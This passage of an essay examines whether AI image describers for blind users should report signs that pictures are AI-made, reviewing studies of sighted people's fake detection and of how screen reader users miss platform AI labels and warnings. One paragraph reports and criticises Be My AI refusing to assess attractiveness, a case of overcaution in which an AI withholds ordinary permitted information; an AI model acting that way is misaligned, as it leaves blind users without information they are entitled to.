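Strangers' names are also the best argument for a maximum on what describers report. Someone who walks through a subway station accepts that other passengers will see her face, but not that any of them can point a phone at her and learn who she is. If describers report only what sighted people can see, she is no more exposed to a blind passenger than to anyone else. Redmond compares the dispute over faces to one over taxis, where a blind passenger's right to bring a guide dog overrides the driver's objection to animals. He thinks society hasn't yet decided whether a blind person's access should also override the objections of people who don't want AI to analyse their faces. His comparison supports describing a face more strongly than it supports naming the person.

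But a privacy rule can do this directly by forbidding describers to name strangers. A maximum would also hold back facts that expose nobody. If a hidden mark in the Aitana Lopez picture records that an AI tool made it, reading the mark out invades no one's privacy, because she doesn't exist. The face filter of September 2023 would presumably have blocked her picture too. File data can include private details, such as where someone took a photo, but a describer can leave those out. Privacy rules go wrong when they don't account for who is affected. One AppleVis user asked for a closer description of his wife in a bikini and was refused on privacy grounds. His wife, who was sitting beside him, laughed and asked why she would have posed for the photo if she wanted privacy.

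Descriptions have to be short, because listeners can't skim speech as easily as sighted people glance at a picture. This is another argument for describing only what sighted people can see, since a describer who may mention anything else has no obvious place to stop. But that limit doesn't keep descriptions short, because the visible details are already endless. Redmond's example of a Be My AI description, of a man beside a lake, runs to nearly 90 words and includes the colour of the lettering on his T-shirt and the patches of blue in the sky. "Made with AI, according to the file" is seven words, and most people who wanted to know whether the man had really been there would happily give up the lettering for it. Brevity is a reason not to add "no sign of AI found" to every holiday photo. The useful test is whether the listener would miss the information if it were left out, which depends on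 why they are asking.

The argument for restraint in judging is harder to answer. OpenAI defined ungrounded inferences as ones that the image and text don't justify, and gave "what job does she have?" as a typical question that invites one. Blind people can't check the answer by looking, so a bad judgment can do them more harm. *Blind users can use AI models as virtual mirrors* quotes the psychologist Helena Lewis-Smith, who notes that blind people can now compare themselves with "what AI might consider the perfect version of them". A describer that sticks to what people can see will make fewer such judgments.

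Bendel shows how that restraint can disadvantage blind users. Be My AI wouldn't assess anyone's attractiveness, on the ground that an AI cannot do so. Bendel considers that untrue, and points out that the refusal partly protects the person in the photo but deprives a blind person of information for choosing a partner. Sighted people can judge attractiveness by looking, so by refusing, the describer provided less than the minimum.

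OpenAI's test allows a statement if the evidence supports it, while a maximum allows it only if sighted people have the same information. Any viewer might conclude "He seems to be relaxed" on fairly thin evidence, so a maximum would allow that statement even where OpenAI's test might not. A signed record that an AI tool made the picture is much better evidence, but a maximum would exclude it because no viewer can see it. Restraint, like the listener's autonomy, therefore counts against shaky verdicts but not against reporting hidden marks like that record. It gave Be My AI a very good reason to avoid verdicts in 2023, because OpenAI had found the model inconsistent at recognising disinformation and warned people not to use it to verify whether something was true. That reason would not apply to a more reliable model.

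### Who gains from silence?

Suppose a describer can read a hidden mark in a fake news picture and the sighted readers of the same page can't. If the describer leaves it out, blind and sighted readers are equally likely to be fooled. The omission makes the blind reader worse off, doesn't help the sighted readers, and benefits only whoever made the fake. Philosophers raise this problem, called the levelling-down objection, against any view that values equality even when it helps nobody.

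Equal ignorance matters in some situations, such as a contest to spot fake pictures, where a describer that read hidden marks would give a player an unfair advantage. But people reading the news aren't competing with each other, and a blind reader who learns that a picture is fake can tell the sighted people around her.

Showing the mark to everyone, as a defender of parity might propose, would be better still, but blind people shouldn't have to wait until a platform does it. A stronger objection is that a describer allowed to go beyond the visible has more room to steer its listeners. Bendel warns that Be My AI's users already depend on the provider's world view and morality, which determine what they may hear. One AppleVis user made a similar complaint and concluded that what mattered was who decides what to block. Both object to a company choosing on the listener's behalf, but limiting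 descriptions to what is visible is also such a choice. Users who want only the visible scene could switch off the extra information, and everyone else could hear it along with its source.

Some describers may limit what they tell users even though nobody has argued for that limit. OpenAI notes that ChatGPT doesn't process an image's original metadata, so a signed record stored there wouldn't reach the model. An app could read the file separately if its developers chose to build that feature.

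### When something looks off

It isn't obvious how much the minimum includes, because people get more from looking at a picture than a list of the objects in it. Kleege's student was surprised by Carver's photo before he could say why. If a sighted person gets a similar unexplained sense that a picture is off "from just looking around", a blind person is owed it too.

Be My AI's habits suggest that a description should include the impression that something looks strange. It called the atmosphere in the picture of the man by the lake "peaceful and scenic" and described Bendel as relaxed. Snyder would have cut both phrases. But a describer that reports the mood of a lake can't reasonably omit the strangeness of a hand for being only an impression.

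Looking wrong doesn't prove that a picture is fake, since many genuine photos look wrong because of a heavy filter or an awkward angle. It is also unclear whose impression the describer should report. An AI model has no first impression of its own, so "this looks off" is at best an estimate of how people would react, and people react differently. The minimum requires the describer to mention the hand if nearly everyone would notice it, but requires no warning about a fake that nearly everyone would take for a photograph. How much parity protects blind users therefore depends on how often sighted people notice fakes.

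## How well sighted people spot fakes

The compensatory view assumes that sighted people can judge whether a picture is real by looking at it, and that blind users miss out on that judgment. Researchers have often tested whether sighted people can do this, usually by showing them a mix of real and fake items and asking which are which.

Two rates measure how well someone spots fakes. The *hit rate* is the share of fake pictures they call fake, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of genuine pictures they call fake. Someone performs at *chance* when the two rates are equal, because their answers then don't help distinguish fake pictures from genuine ones. For example, a person who calls every picture fake performs at chance, because both rates are 100%.

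Many studies report only accuracy, the share of all answers that were right. If half the items are fake, accuracy at chance is 50%. A hit rate, the share of fakes called fake, is at chance when it equals the share of genuine items called fake. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) showed silent five-second clips of people speaking to volunteer students, mostly from technical universities. The students caught 52.6% of the clips from seven recent video generators, which the paper describes as "barely above chance". But they called only 24.0% of the genuine clips fake, so they called fakes fake more than twice as often as genuine clips. They were at chance with one generator, LTX 2.3, when it started from the first frame of a genuine video. They called 25.2% of those clips fake, about the same share as for genuine ones.

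### Early results with faces

The belief that people can't spot fakes rests largely on studies of faces. In *Testing Human Ability To Detect "Deepfake" Images of Human Faces*, Bray, Johnson and Kleinberg (2022) asked 280 people to judge whether each of 20 faces was real. The fakes came from StyleGAN2, a 2020 generator that makes portraits of people who don't exist. Participants were right 62% of the time. Three of the four groups got simple help, but it didn't significantly improve their accuracy. Accuracy ranged from 85% on the easiest picture to 30% on the hardest, and for one picture in five most answers were wrong. Participants were about equally confident on all the pictures.

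*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled 56 papers. The preprint, *As good as chance*, covered 86,155 participants and put accuracy at 55.5% overall and 53.2% for images. The uncertainty range for images is 42% to 65%, so people could be anywhere from slightly worse than guessing to moderately good. *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026), a newer review that covers only still pictures of faces, found 56.1% accuracy across 36 studies. It concluded that people do better than chance, though results differed greatly between studies.

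The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) repeats the finding that people often do no better than chance, which is a fair summary of the average. But a describer has to deal with one picture at a time. An average accuracy of 56% could come from fakes that are all slightly detectable or from a mix of obvious and undetectable ones, and these two cases call for different descriptions.

### Five face generators, before and after training

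Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on this in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, which compares generators directly. They recruited people online and kept 524 after excluding those who failed attention checks, left answers out or rushed. Each participant saw fakes from one of five generators, assigned at random, mixed with genuine portraits from FFHQ, a public collection of Flickr photographs. Three of the generators, StyleGAN2, StyleGAN3 and GRAM-HD, are an older type built specifically for faces. The other two, Stable Diffusion 3.5 (SD3.5) and the image generator OpenAI offered through GPT-5, make pictures of anything from a written prompt.

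Participants first answered 20 questions without help. In ten they saw a single picture and said whether it was real. In the other ten they saw a real and a fake face side by side and picked the real one. They then watched a short training video, did some practice questions with explanations, and answered 20 more questions with new pictures. Half the groups had general training on the flaws of all five generators, and half had training tailored to the generator they were being tested on.

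The table gives average accuracy on the single pictures, which are closer to what people meet online.

| Generator | Before general training | After general training | Before tailored training | After tailored training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StyleGAN2 (2020) | 56.5% | 67.6% | 58.0% | 68.4% |
| StyleGAN3 (2021) | 65.3% | 72.0% | 65.1% | 79.2% |
| GRAM-HD (2023) | 72.8% | 77.3% | 70.0% | 83.3% |
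| SD3.5 (2024) | 88.0% | 81.2% | 89.4% | 97.4% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 75.1% | 75.7% | 82.0% | 93.9% |

Untrained people were worst at spotting fakes from the oldest generator and much better at spotting those from the two newest. The two "before" columns come from different people doing the same task, so the difference between their GPT-5 scores (75.1% and 82.0%) shows how much results can vary by chance with about 50 people in a group. The difference between StyleGAN2 and SD3.5 is far larger.

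Guo and colleagues attribute the pattern to the kind of flaw each generator leaves. They inspected 100 pictures from each. Pictures from the older generators tended to have local faults, such as mismatched earrings or hair that merged into the skin, and the odd diamond-shaped skin texture in StyleGAN3 faces only became clear under magnification. The GPT-5 portraits had no faulty teeth, ears, eyes or earrings, but more than half looked too perfect and idealised, a giveaway that a viewer can notice without searching for flaws.

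Another possible explanation is that StyleGAN2's fakes resembled the genuine photographs more closely than GPT-5's did. The version of StyleGAN2 that Bray and colleagues tested learned to make faces from FFHQ, the same collection that supplied the genuine photographs. GPT-5 worked from written prompts, and its portraits may have stood out because they looked different from FFHQ's Flickr snapshots. Those differences wouldn't help people spot fakes among studio portraits.

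Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, make this less worrying. They had ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3 produce portraits that mirrored real ones from FFHQ, and 1,664 people still averaged 85.2% accuracy on a mix of real and fake portraits. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), which uses the same kind of portraits, raises the possibility that people are getting better at this by learning the signs as they see more AI pictures in everyday life, but its data can't test this.

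Training mostly helped, but general training made people more likely to call genuine photographs fake in the groups whose fakes came from SD3.5, StyleGAN3 or GPT-5, and the SD3.5 group ended up less accurate than it began. Tailored training caused neither problem. Five months later, 342 participants returned and repeated the last test without seeing the training again. Changes in the groups' average accuracy ranged from −7.3 to +6.4 percentage points, and none was statistically significant. The participants had seen those pictures before, but they did about as well on 20 new single pictures. Those who returned may have been more motivated than those who didn't.

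Parity therefore depends even more on which sighted viewer blind users are compared with. An untrained viewer can tell very little about whether a StyleGAN2 face is fake, while someone who has spent a few minutes learning about GPT-5 portraits is right 94% of the time. If schools and platforms teach sighted people to recognise AI pictures, the gap between them and blind users will grow unless descriptions mention the signs of a fake.

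### Video and everyday photographs

Faces are a narrow test, since blind users also hear descriptions of broken goods, street scenes and news footage. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, Chen and Goh (2026) showed 195 adults aged 21 to 40 short videos of public figures, with sound. Each person watched two genuine videos and two fakes. Together they caught 282 of 390 fakes (72%) and called 82 of 390 genuine videos fake (21%). That is well above chance, and much better than one would guess from the reviews.

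Participants' average confidence was almost identical for fakes (3.56 out of 5) and genuine videos (3.57), although they were wrong more often about the fakes. A blind person who asks a sighted friend about a video can't assume the friend will sound less sure when mistaking a fake for a genuine video.

Asking more friends doesn't solve the problem either. Soprano, Cioci and Mizzaro (2026), in *Beyond Seeing Is Believing*, collected ten opinions on each of 96 videos, some genuine and some with altered sound, pictures or both. Individual viewers missed the alteration 55% of the time in one set of videos and 37% in the other. A majority vote cleared most of the genuine videos that individuals had wrongly suspected, but it can't correct a mistake that most viewers make, and it still missed 72% of the altered videos in the first set and 44% in the second.

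The most useful test with still pictures of ordinary objects is in *Can You Trust What You See?* by Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026). They gathered 200 genuine photographs of the sort people send to support a complaint or an insurance claim, such as dented cars, spoiled food, cracked screens and receipts. GPT-4o wrote a detailed description of each photograph, and six image generators each made a fake from that description. Each description therefore fit one genuine photograph and six fakes. Blind people who rely on descriptions face much the same problem, because an accurate description of a picture may not reveal whether it is fake.

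The 136 participants, who had no forensic training, each judged ten genuine pictures and ten fakes. Their false-alarm rate was 35.8%. Their hit rate depended enormously on the generator:

- Qwen-Image-Plus: 93.0%
- Hunyuan-Image-3.0: 83.1%
- Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image: 62.4%
- GPT-Image-1.5: 52.5%
- Flux-2-Max: 51.0%
- Gemini-3-Pro-Image: 48.5%

The paper calls the results for the last two indistinguishable from chance. They are somewhat better than chance when compared with the false-alarm rate, but still not very reliable. Results also depended on what the picture showed. People called 51.3% of genuine receipts fake, so a sighted helper's suspicion of a receipt is weak evidence that it is fake. Confidence was a better guide to accuracy here than in the video study, with accuracy rising from about 30% when people were quite unsure to 82% when they were certain. The fastest fifth of answers were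 right 72% of the time and the slowest fifth 61%, presumably because people spent longer on pictures they couldn't judge.

A video generator's public leaderboard rating is a poor guide to how often people will spot its fakes. Grok Imagine 1.0 had the highest rating of the seven generators tested by Shykula and colleagues, yet the students caught 76.5% of its clips. LTX 2.3 had one of the lower ratings, but the students performed at chance level on clips it animated from a real frame. People who vote for the nicer video may well be favoring the polish that helps viewers recognize a fake.

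How the pictures are selected also makes a large difference. Pavão, whose participants scored only 54%, built his test from Midjourney pictures chosen to be difficult. Guo and colleagues and Tan and colleagues used the generators' output without picking out the best pictures. A hoaxer will choose carefully, as Pavão did, so fakes meant to deceive are probably harder to spot than an ordinary sample from the same generator.

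### Why people may do worse outside the laboratory

Participants in these experiments know that some items are fake and that their job is to find them. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023) showed people in the UK five videos of Tom Cruise without telling them that any might be fake, then asked whether anything had seemed out of the ordinary. The share who said yes was not detectably different between those whose set included a deepfake (32.9%) and those who saw only genuine videos (34.1%).

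Another group was told beforehand that at least one of the five videos was fake. Only 21.6% selected just the deepfake, while nearly half selected more than one video. Choosing one video at random would have been right 20% of the time. The exact figures may not apply to other deepfakes, since this was a single, high-quality one, but the unwarned group was in roughly the same position as someone scrolling through a news feed.

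*Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (2026), a study of a Reddit forum where people judge pictures together, makes a related criticism, that earlier research relies mostly on fixed items and explicit tasks. In ordinary life, nobody asks people to judge whether a picture is fake, so they have to become suspicious before they check for signs such as the wrong number of fingers.

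The proportion of fakes also affects the results. Half the items were fake in most of these tests, and three-quarters in the one by Soprano and colleagues. Shykula and colleagues didn't tell their students the proportion, but the students' answers still tended towards an even split. People who expect that many fakes will call more items fake, which raises both their hit rate and their false-alarm rate. Where fakes are rarer, people would probably miss a larger share of them.

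Accuracy also depends on how common fakes are. A person who believes every picture catches no fakes, but scores 50% on a test where half the pictures are fake and 95% on a feed where one in twenty is.

Viewing conditions are often worse, too. Kim and Kim's participants were 3.65 percentage points more accurate on computers than on phones, and accuracy fell with age, more steeply among phone users. Participants chose their own devices, so the difference may not be due entirely to the screen.

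Some laboratory conditions make fakes harder to spot than they would be in everyday life. Tan and colleagues didn't let people zoom in, Shykula and colleagues removed the sound, and none of the still-picture tests showed who had posted the picture or what others were saying about it, which a suspicious person would want to check. Motivated people with time do reasonably well. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) gave 32 US government analysts unlimited time and let them zoom in on scenes that ranged from portraits to candid groups. The analysts were right 72% of the time. Their accuracy rose by 9 percentage points after half an hour of training, mainly because they suspected fewer genuine photographs. However, the fakes came from older generators.

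Kamali and colleagues also describe a case from December 2025, when someone posted an AI-generated picture of a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster after a minor earthquake. Network Rail stopped the trains until it could inspect the bridge, and 32 services ran late. Stopping the trains was probably right whether or not anyone believed the picture, because examining it more closely couldn't have shown that the bridge was safe.

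### Blind and sighted listeners compared

*Uncovering Human Traits in Determining Real and Spoofed Audio* (Han, Mitra and Billah, 2024), a Pennsylvania State University study, tested how well blind people judge fakes when the evidence is accessible to them, in this case as sound. Thirty blind and 30 sighted people each heard 96 short clips and said whether each was genuine human speech. Both groups were right 59% of the time.

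Blind listeners recognised 91% of the text-to-speech clips, in which a computer reads out text, against 84% for sighted listeners, but they caught only 58% of the deepfake clips, against 71%. Both groups caught fewer than half of the recordings of a real voice that someone had played back and recorded again.

The participants' comments suggest why. Blind people compared each clip with the synthetic speech they hear all day from their screen readers, listening for breathing, emotion or a stumble. A deepfake with those human traits could therefore pass as real. Sighted people tended to imagine a face saying the words and grew suspicious if they couldn't.

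The researchers chose clips that a machine classifier had got wrong with high confidence, so these percentages are for clips that were unusually difficult, at least for a machine. Only eight of the 96 clips were text-to-speech and eight were deepfakes, so the overall tie mostly reflects the other 80, which were genuine or re-recorded.

Still, the study counts against the idea that blind people are more gullible. They did as well overall as sighted people when both had the same evidence, and better with the kind of fake they knew best. Their difficulty with pictures is that they can't see the evidence. That is a reason for describers to report visible cues consistently, since listeners might learn from experience what a certain kind of smooth skin usually means, as they have with synthetic voices. But a description carries much less information than a voice, and the study didn't test whether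 people could spot fakes from descriptions.

### What a sighted opinion is worth

Suppose a blind shopkeeper receives photographs of damaged goods, half genuine and half generated by Gemini-3-Pro-Image, and asks a sighted colleague about each. If she performs like the average participant in Tan et al.'s test, she will be right about 58% of the time when she says "fake" and about 55% of the time when she says "real". That is only slightly better than tossing a coin, and an AI describer that copied sighted people's judgments would be no more help to him.

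The compensatory view's premise fails for pictures like these, as it does for the subway picture, because sighted people can hardly tell whether they are fake. A reliable warning would go beyond parity by making the shopkeeper harder to fool than his colleague. He should get it because he is about to refund money for a parcel that was never damaged, and his colleague would benefit from the same warning.

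The same participants caught 93% of the fakes made with Qwen-Image-Plus, so the experiments don't support leaving authenticity out of descriptions on the grounds that everyone is in the same position. A blind shopkeeper who hears only "a cracked mug on a kitchen table" can't spot these fakes the way his sighted competitors can.

On present evidence, sighted people have a clear advantage in spotting glossy portraits from SD3.5 and, to a lesser extent, from ChatGPT and Imagen 3. They also have a clear advantage with everyday scenes from weaker generators, jokes like the embracing Davids, and any picture with a visibly malformed hand. They have little or no advantage with StyleGAN2 faces unless they have had training, with everyday photographs from the best recent generators, or with pictures that someone has picked out for realism. The Aitana Lopez subway picture probably belongs in this second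 group, since Ide and colleagues expected sighted people to struggle with it. These groups will change as generators change, and sighted people's advantage may grow for some pictures and shrink for others.

Obvious fakes are often less dangerous than convincing ones, because sighted readers would point them out in the comments. But they can embarrass a blind person in a way that a perfect fake can't, because someone can share one in earnest when all their sighted friends recognise it as AI at a glance. The demand for equal access was about giving blind people the information that sighted people already have.

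The parity principle already covers these pictures, but they may have no obvious error, such as a sixth finger, to report. Kim and Kim asked participants what they had based their judgments on, and among phone users the answers associated with higher accuracy were texture, a painting-like appearance and intuition. A describer may make such evidence sound like a compliment, for example by calling an artificially smooth face "flawless". Saying that "the whole picture has a polished, slightly painted look" would be closer to what sighted people see, without making any claim about where the picture came from.

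Out-of-context photographs fall outside all these experiments, which asked only whether something was artificial or altered.

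## AI labels and misinformation warnings on social platforms

Social platforms attach written notices such as "AI info" to some AI-made posts, so sighted people can learn that a picture is AI-made without finding flaws in it. The notices are most valuable on pictures that sighted people can't judge by eye. Blind users mostly miss them, even though the notices are text, which screen readers generally handle well.

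### Twelve AI-made posts

Ide and colleagues, who used the subway post in their interviews, give the fullest account of how this happens. They interviewed 15 sighted people and 13 blind or low-vision people over Zoom, for about an hour each. Of the 13, four were totally blind, seven had some light perception and two were legally blind. Participants shared their screens, opened posts the researchers had picked and talked through what they made of them. The researchers noted which signs of AI participants found without help, then nudged them towards the ones they had missed.

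The 12 posts came from YouTube, TikTok and Instagram. Eight were videos, two were songs and two were still pictures. They included a Toys "R" Us commercial, a scene from *The Great Gatsby* with a swapped face, and a satirical speech in favour of letting minors gamble. Something on or around each post showed that AI was involved, but only four posts had a label from the platform's own system. For the others, people had to rely on the creator's title, description, hashtags or profile, on words written across the picture, or on other users' comments. For a video of Lil Miquela, another virtual influencer, the comments were the only sign the researchers listed.

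The table gives the number of people in each group who noticed each kind of sign without prompting.

| Sign of AI | Sighted (of 15) | Blind or low vision (of 13) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Title | 4 | 5 |
| Hashtags | 4 | 4 |
| Description | 8 | 3 |
| Comments | 6 | 1 |
| Visible watermark | 8 | 0 |
| Single-line platform label | 5 | 0 |
| Platform label inside the expanded description | 1 | 1 |
| Platform label that rotates with the location | 1 | 0 |

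One of the watermarks was the name of the music app Suno.

The groups are small, but chance is unlikely to explain the widest gap, for watermarks. Eight of the 28 people noticed a watermark, and all eight were sighted. If noticing it were unrelated to sight, that would happen about once in 480 tries. Chance would produce a gap like the one for the single-line label about once in 33 tries, and a gap like the one for descriptions about once in nine, so the descriptions row is only suggestive.

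Blind participants were at least as good as sighted ones at using titles to recognize AI content. A screen reader announces the title as soon as the page opens, and one woman said this let her tell immediately that a YouTube video was AI. The researchers listed the title as a sign for just one post, a short film with "A.I. Film" in its name, so the comparison may depend largely on that film.

The counts measure only noticing. Every post involved AI, so the study could not measure a false-alarm rate. The interviews were also about AI from the start, which probably made both groups more alert than usual. The groups differed in expertise as well as sight, since six of the 15 sighted participants had a background in AI or machine learning, compared with two of the 13 blind participants.

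Some of the numbers are also low because of the devices participants used. Instagram's rotating label appeared only in its phone app, and most participants used laptops. YouTube had a single-line label too, but it didn't appear in web browsers at the time. The platforms may have redesigned their labels since the study came out in May 2025.

### Why screen reader users miss the labels

A sighted person sees a post and the writing around it more or less at once, but a screen reader speaks one thing at a time, so its users save effort by jumping from heading to heading or link to link. Jumping between headings works only if the platform has marked them in the page's code, because the screen reader skips text that merely looks like a heading.

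One blind participant (P8) said the page's lack of a proper heading structure was a bigger problem with single-line labels than their placement. Nothing alerted him to a label as he moved through the page from the top. Sighted participants liked TikTok's label because it was short and in bold type, which one said draws the eye without getting in the way. Bold type normally doesn't change what a screen reader user hears.

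Another participant, P12, who works in digital accessibility, proposed a heading labeling the content as AI-generated, with the explanation of how it was made directly beneath it. Otherwise, she said, people would have to skim the whole description to find the notice.

She was talking about YouTube, which put its notice inside the description, behind a "more" button. One blind person and one sighted person found it unprompted. The blind participant thought someone had edited the video, but not necessarily with AI. That is a fair reading, since the notice said "Altered or synthetic content" and then that sound or visuals "were edited or digitally generated". P12 called this wording legalese and doubted that people with cognitive disabilities could follow it.

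YouTube's notice was poorly designed for sighted and blind users alike. Fourteen sighted participants missed it, so coding it perfectly for screen readers would only have brought blind users to the same level.

Instagram's rotating label was also confusing. A sighted participant said that once she had seen "New York" in that spot, she wouldn't look again because she would think she had already read it. She also expected an AI notice near the bottom of a post, where TikTok puts it. A screen reader would presumably read whichever text was showing when it reached the label, and a listener who heard "New York" would have no reason to go back. The study can't confirm this because so few participants opened the phone app.

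When a video plays, its soundtrack also interferes with the screen reader. A woman over 65 was asked to explore the description of a YouTube video, but the video started playing by itself and she didn't know which of the two voices to listen to. P12 said that blind people don't engage with the screen during a video because it means splitting their attention between two streams of sound. Sighted participants got absorbed in videos too, and some read the surrounding text only afterwards, but they could read it without drowning out the video. Still pictures avoid this problem because they are silent, but they also lack the sound that blind participants mainly relied on to judge whether something was AI.

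Labels written inside the picture are the hardest for blind users to access. Two of the TikTok posts had captions such as "AI commercial" and "AI Cover" written across the video. Sighted people found these hard to overlook, while blind participants generally didn't know they were there. The words are part of the image, so a screen reader has no text to speak, and adding a heading to the platform wouldn't change that. Someone has to read the words in the picture and relay them, which is a describer's job under even the strictest version of "say what you see".

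Comments are plain text, but they are far down the page. Six sighted participants looked at them, and one discovered that an influencer was virtual after a comment about AI influencers taking over the world made her click on the profile. Several blind participants said they would normally check the comments on a suspicious post, but in the sessions they spent most of their time near the top of the page because each step down takes another command. The comments were not a reliable source, since one sighted participant found commenters arguing about whether a post was AI.

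### Before the picture or after it

A sighted viewer may see an "AI info" label first even when it is at the bottom of the screen. Screen reader users hear content lower on the page later, so many will have moved on before they reach the label.

Most participants who discussed timing wanted the AI notice before the content. The woman who mentioned the two competing voices wanted a disclaimer before the video ran so that she could hear it. P10, a totally blind man, thought attention was highest at the start, and he didn't want a notice running throughout because he would be trying to follow the video. A sighted participant wanted the notice afterwards because he thought people who know in advance that something is AI are biased and might not listen to it.

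Putting an AI label before an image description can bias the listener. "AI-generated image: a woman stands in a subway station" makes the listener suspicious of the woman from the start. If the notice comes at the end, the listener has already pictured a real woman and has to revise that picture. Sighted people may see the label and the image together or in either order, so neither spoken order exactly reproduces their experience. Putting the notice first is still safer because someone who skips ahead partway through will already have heard it. The bias also does little harm when the notice is true.

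Participants also differed on the form a notice should take, and blind participants leaned towards sound. One preferred a spoken prompt to a pop-up, because a badly coded page can put a pop-up anywhere on the screen and she might be unable to close it. Others wanted the notice inside the video itself so that nobody would have to search for it. To keep notices short, Ide and colleagues suggest giving the information in layers. Everyone would get the label "AI-generated", people who wanted more could learn which tool made which part, and a full record would be available on request. They also want platforms to publish this information in one standard machine-readable format, so that a screen reader could fetch it regardless of where each company puts its label.

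### Two blind views of what alt text is for

P12 and P10, who are both totally blind, wanted people to know when something is AI, but they disagreed about whether AI labels and misinformation warnings belong in image descriptions.

P12 wanted disclosure but thought it was "not the job of alt text". She wanted the heading she had proposed for YouTube, and she wanted platforms to check posts with software and then have people verify the results.

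P10 wanted descriptions to include "this image is AI", and based the idea on a note that Facebook and Microsoft Word already add to the image descriptions they write. The note comes at the end and says that the description was automatically generated.

His example also shows how the idea could go wrong. If a description ends with "AI-generated", the listener can't tell whether AI made the picture or only the description. Often it made both, and each calls for a different kind of caution. "The image is AI-generated" and "AI wrote this description" are longer but unambiguous.

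P12's heading would work for videos and songs as well as pictures, and would limit the description to what its author can see. P10's sentence would reach people who skim a feed and hear the description but never visit the heading. A platform could do both, and the repetition would take the listener a second or two. This would have taken little work on Instagram, because the company already had the subway description and the label.

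### Misinformation warnings and the 72.4% figure

An AI label indicates where a picture came from, so it doesn't address out-of-context images, such as the old photograph of the flooded station. For false claims about genuine pictures, platforms have used misinformation warnings, leaving the post up but attaching a notice that it may mislead.

Blind users have trouble with these too. For *I Don't Think TikTok Really Cares About the Truth*, Sharevski and Zeidieh (2025) interviewed 13 blind or low-vision TikTok users and found the warnings inaccessible in 93% of cases. The figure presumably counts encounters with warnings rather than people, since 12 out of 13 is 92%. The participants proposed "audio frictions", sounds or speech that interrupt the listener, give the warning and explain why the content might be false or harmful. The explanation matters as much as the interruption, because "this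 photograph is several years old" helps far more with the flood photograph than "this may be misleading".

According to Ide and colleagues, warnings on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok were ineffective for 72.4% of visually impaired users because of poor accessibility and interface design. That number is easy to misread. They cite a 2023 paper by Filipo Sharevski and Aziz Zeidieh. Slides from the pair's August 2023 talk, *Designing and Conducting Usability Research on Social Media Misinformation*, appear to describe the same interviews and let readers work out where the number came from.

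The researchers interviewed 29 people, 23 of whom used a screen reader. According to the slides, 62% of them didn't notice or pay attention when their screen reader spoke the text of a warning, and only 28% used the warnings to judge whether a post was accurate. That 28% corresponds to eight people, which leaves 21, or 72.4%, who didn't use them. The widely repeated 72.4% figure therefore almost certainly refers to people who didn't use the warnings, not people who couldn't access them.

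Some of the blind participants' objections to the warnings had nothing to do with blindness. Facebook didn't say who its fact-checkers were or why anyone should believe them. YouTube's notice had several links and confusing text. Some participants saw the warnings as an intrusion on free speech, and one suggestion on the slides is to remove them entirely. Sighted people might ignore warnings for the same reasons, and the study had no sighted group, so it can't show how much worse off the blind participants were. Accessibility was still a large part of the problem. The slides report that TikTok's label was so obscure that nobody could notice it. *Inclusive Security*, a DePaul University web page about the team's research, describes the warnings as "hard to spot" and of little or no value to blind users.

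*I thought it was my mistake, but it's really the design* (2025), a study of blind people's use of reporting and blocking tools on Facebook and X, cites the same work more cautiously. It says many participants didn't notice the labels, which were "effectively invisible" to them. But the 62% figure suggests that, at least some of the time, the screen reader spoke the warning aloud and the listener didn't heed it.

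Warnings on social platforms can be hard to recognise through a screen reader. One label read "Get the facts about COVID-19". Sighted users can see from its box and position that it belongs to the post above. A screen reader user hears one more sentence between a post and a row of buttons, and could easily mistake it for an advertisement. The slides describe it as an "out-of-nowhere suggestion". Participants wanted each warning to be a separate element that they could move to and act on, placed before the post and perhaps introduced by a sound or vibration. People with some sight asked for larger type and colours that stood out from the rest of the app.

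### A test with people's own email

The same researchers then tested warnings under more realistic conditions in *Assessing Suspicious Emails with Banner Warnings Among Blind and Low-Vision Users* (Sharevski and Zeidieh, 2024). Twenty-one people went through their spam folders using their own accounts, devices and screen readers or magnifiers. Nineteen used Gmail and two used Outlook. The researchers wanted everyone to encounter a phishing warning, so they secretly arranged for each person to receive a genuine sign-up message from Amazon Web Services that Gmail's filter tends to flag by mistake. Fourteen of the Gmail users received it with the warning attached. The researchers explained the deception afterwards.

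Most participants could hear or magnify the text of the Gmail warning, but many missed or ignored it, and the researchers had to direct them back to it. For several people, the screen reader read "phishing" aloud before the sender's name. This didn't help much because people were listening for the sender and the subject, and weren't expecting another word first.

Many blind people set their screen readers to talk much faster than ordinary speech. One participant said that at that pace he couldn't tell the warning, which sighted people see as a red box, from the rest of the message's header. Some participants also stopped paying attention to warnings after the first one or two.

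A platform can make every word of a warning available to a screen reader and still fail to warn the person using it. Colour, size and position help sighted people recognise a notice and tell what it is about. If equal access means the same evidence, the describer or screen reader has to supply some substitute for these cues. The participants suggested a short tone before and after the warning, so that people who listen at high speed can hear where it begins and ends. They wanted to be able to turn the tones off or choose their own. They also proposed better wording, such as "Gmail marked this email as a phishing/spam; tab to see why".

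There is a little evidence, from email, that such changes work. Sharevski and Zeidieh cite an earlier experiment in which a bell and a short spoken alert, with details available through a shortcut key, got more attention from blind users than Gmail's own design did. People would soon tire of a tone on every AI-made picture in a feed and learn to ignore it, as they did the banners. A tone seems more sensible for a warning that a news photograph is false than for a label on an influencer's AI-made holiday picture.

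"Tab to see why" is probably the best of the suggestions. One participant said that if Gmail told him it had detected a fake address like "arnazon.com", he would know to look for that trick in future. A reason also lets people overrule a mistaken warning, and the phishing warning in this study was mistaken. Participants had already had to search their spam folders for messages they needed, including login codes. A blind person who hears that a picture is AI-generated needs a reason too, because "the creator says so" and "our software detected it" deserve different amounts of trust.

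### Judging websites without seeing them

People who miss the warnings don't believe everything. In 2016, before any platform labelled AI pictures, Abdolrahmani and Kuber's *Should I Trust It When I Cannot See It?* compared how 11 blind and 11 sighted people judged the credibility of websites. Each person rated ten pages on subjects such as autism, personal debt and organic food, using a scale from 1 to 5. Experts in those subjects had rated the same pages for an earlier study.

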